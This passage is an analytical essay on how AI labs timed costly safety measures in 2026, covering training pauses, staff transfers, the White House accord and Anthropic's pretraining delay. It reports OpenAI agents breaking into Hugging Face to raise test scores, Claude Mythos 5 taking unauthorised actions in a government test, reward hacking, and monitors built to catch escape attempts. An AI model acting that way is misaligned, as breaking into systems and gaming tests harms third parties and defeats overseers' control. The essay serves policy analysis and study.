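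A California law may also have influenced the changes. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a stricter framework gives a company more ways to break the law. That could be one reason Anthropic promised less in February, but it had supported the bill and cited competition as the reason for the change.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the pause covered only some training and lasted two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for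 several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model can learn to cheat on the test or take harmful actions if that increases its reward. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 kept treating its environment as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

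The pauses are the clearest cases of labs taking costly safety measures only after a warning. Even then, the labs had a commercial reason to act, since a model that cheats to get a reward is also a worse product. Because OpenAI's break-in also harmed another company, it would have been hard to keep private, and a lab protecting its reputation would probably have paused too.

OpenAI then introduced monitors meant to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the activity automatically. The pause requires no further decision by anyone under commercial pressure, although OpenAI can still change the settings. Anthropic built a similar system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

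Some of Anthropic's spending came before the incidents, as it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. The same month, it restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at hacking, and this public warning sign may explain the timing. Security also protects the product, because a rival with stolen weights could sell the same model. Anthropic did not wait for a public embarrassment, but the transfer isn't a clear case of early spending on work with no commercial use.

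In September, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or seriously deceive people, and he compared studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet.

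This is a nearly complete argument for deferral. Amodei argued that waiting had stopped being worthwhile because safety research had become more productive and the danger looked closer. OpenAI reasoned the opposite way in 2023, when it pledged compute while models were still weak. However, Amodei published his argument after changing his mind, so it is weaker evidence than a 2023 forecast that named the abilities at which he would want to slow down.

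### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary and explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the United States will keep relying on self-regulation. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other".

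The accord added little penalty for neglecting safety, since it is a moral commitment with no fines. It might still have changed behaviour by giving each company some assurance that its rivals would hold back, which matters if labs will hold back only when they expect others to. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's earlier that month, before the accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

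### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to better protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred.

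Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which held up some launches. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

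The table sets out the main decisions of 2026 in order.

| Decision | What had happened before | How easily the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, from April | No known break-in, but a new model was unusually good at hacking | Easily, by moving them back |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | The pause was temporary, but the time is lost |
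| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents, one in a UK government test | The same |
| Anthropic commits to outside evaluators, in September | The break-ins, and faster AI progress since the summer | With some embarrassment, since the commitment is public |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, from November | No new incident, according to Amodei | It can start in January or extend the delay |
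| Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait | It had met its threshold for faster AI research | Easily, since it is an experiment |

The six-week delay may cost Anthropic a fair amount of money. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, a figure assumed here for illustration, Anthropic would lose about $0.8 billion in sales at the third-quarter rate. It could still use the chips for customers or experiments in the meantime.

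That flexibility is also why the delay does little to slow AI progress. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research continues during the six weeks, and the company can use what it learns when pretraining starts. If a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of the later danger, as Gan assumes, three more days would remove less than 1 percent. The security work could matter more, because Anthropic cannot recall a stolen model.

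The shorter wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

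Staff transfers may be the part that takes the most from capability research. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were following them, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Each transfer moves labor from capability research to safety work, whereas a pretraining delay can leave the same people doing other capability work. The company can move staff back, but a researcher who has spent six months on a new problem would need time to readjust.

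Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably speak out if the pause were fake. The outside evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them compare its training plans from before and after the decision.

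### Conviction, reputation and pressure

Amodei worked on AI risk years before he founded Anthropic. His conviction helps explain why the company does more safety work than its products strictly need, but a belief he has held for a decade cannot by itself explain a decision made in November 2026. He cites faster AI progress and the Hugging Face break-in, which are the kinds of news a lab should respond to under the timing rule.

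No new incident prompted the delay, but in September he had given the OpenAI break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. He had also written that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to them.

A wish to impress investors before the share sale explains the delay less well. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after a record $81 billion offering. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus a pretraining delay of more than a month to guard against theft. This was probably the same delay. Anthropic also warned buyers in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against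 competitors and affect its revenue growth. A company using the delay to sell shares would be unlikely to present it mainly as a risk.

Nolan notes that the shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement. This suggests that any loss investors saw in a six-week delay was small. It does not show that investors like restraint, since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

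Reputation with staff and lawmakers is harder to dismiss as a motive. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. In the days around its market debut, a coalition declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Amodei was also asking Congress for a law that would bind his rivals, and that request is more persuasive from a company that has already given something up. He acknowledges the force of such motives in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then usually became more interested in adopting it.

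Pressure from staff has changed since 2024, when OpenAI researchers who wanted more resources for safety mostly left one at a time. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees across several companies signed a statement asking for tools to slow the whole field. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within hours. Dissatisfied staff are a bigger threat to a lab when its leaders publicly agree with them and its rivals are hiring. This pressure may have contributed to the training pauses that followed, though Altman attributed OpenAI's to the break-in.

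Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Anthropic's motives. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that Amodei has to believe careful engineering can make the risks small, since nothing else would justify racing to build the technology. On that reading, Anthropic picks measures that improve safety without giving up its lead. A six-week delay with research continuing fits this reading well. Anthropic has set a stricter condition for a full pause, which would require all the leading labs to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

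Regulation probably had less influence. The accord is voluntary, and the law that Amodei wants does not exist. Existing liability law does apply, and he argues that complying with a new safety law should not protect companies from liability. But the pauses and the delay did not follow any change in liability closely enough to show its effect.

### How the predictions did

The first four rows of the table are predictions of the timing rule. The last two come from the simpler accounts, in which a lab gives safety a fixed budget or does safety work to protect its reputation.

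| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap work and work that improves products comes first | Supported | OpenAI closed teams with distant aims but kept people on product safety, and all three labs added misuse safeguards before they were sure they needed them |
| Costly work with no commercial use waits for a warning | Supported, with exceptions | OpenAI and Anthropic paused training only after break-ins |
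| Greater liability brings costly work forward | Undecided | No decision clearly follows a change in liability |
| Shorter timelines replace slow projects with quick ones | Undecided | Anthropic moved staff into safety from capability work |
| New safety work draws its staff from other safety work | Contradicted | Anthropic drew them from product and capability teams |
| Labs respond mainly to what outsiders can see | Undecided | Most known responses followed public events, but the timing rule could explain those responses too |

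The second verdict depends on how much weight to give the 2023 pledge. OpenAI formed a team and paid for some research before any warning, so the prediction is not strictly true. But the company didn't deliver the expensive part of what it had pledged. Labs can easily promise work years in advance if nobody can enforce the promise, so spending is a better test than announcements.

Anthropic's moves in 2026 come close to supporting the fourth prediction. Amodei thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer, and most of the work that gained staff can help with the next model. But the rule also implies that a lab should take people off slow safety projects, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic did. It may instead have wanted more safety work of every kind.

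Evidence against the fixed-budget account does not establish the timing rule. A lab could move 100 people into safety because its leaders were frightened or because valued colleagues were threatening to leave, without weighing the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks. Private warnings would best distinguish between the accounts, but labs have disclosed few of them. A smaller test will come in January. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. If outside evaluators find the security or alignment work unfinished and the company starts pretraining anyway, it will have dropped its new standard as soon as keeping it required a longer delay.
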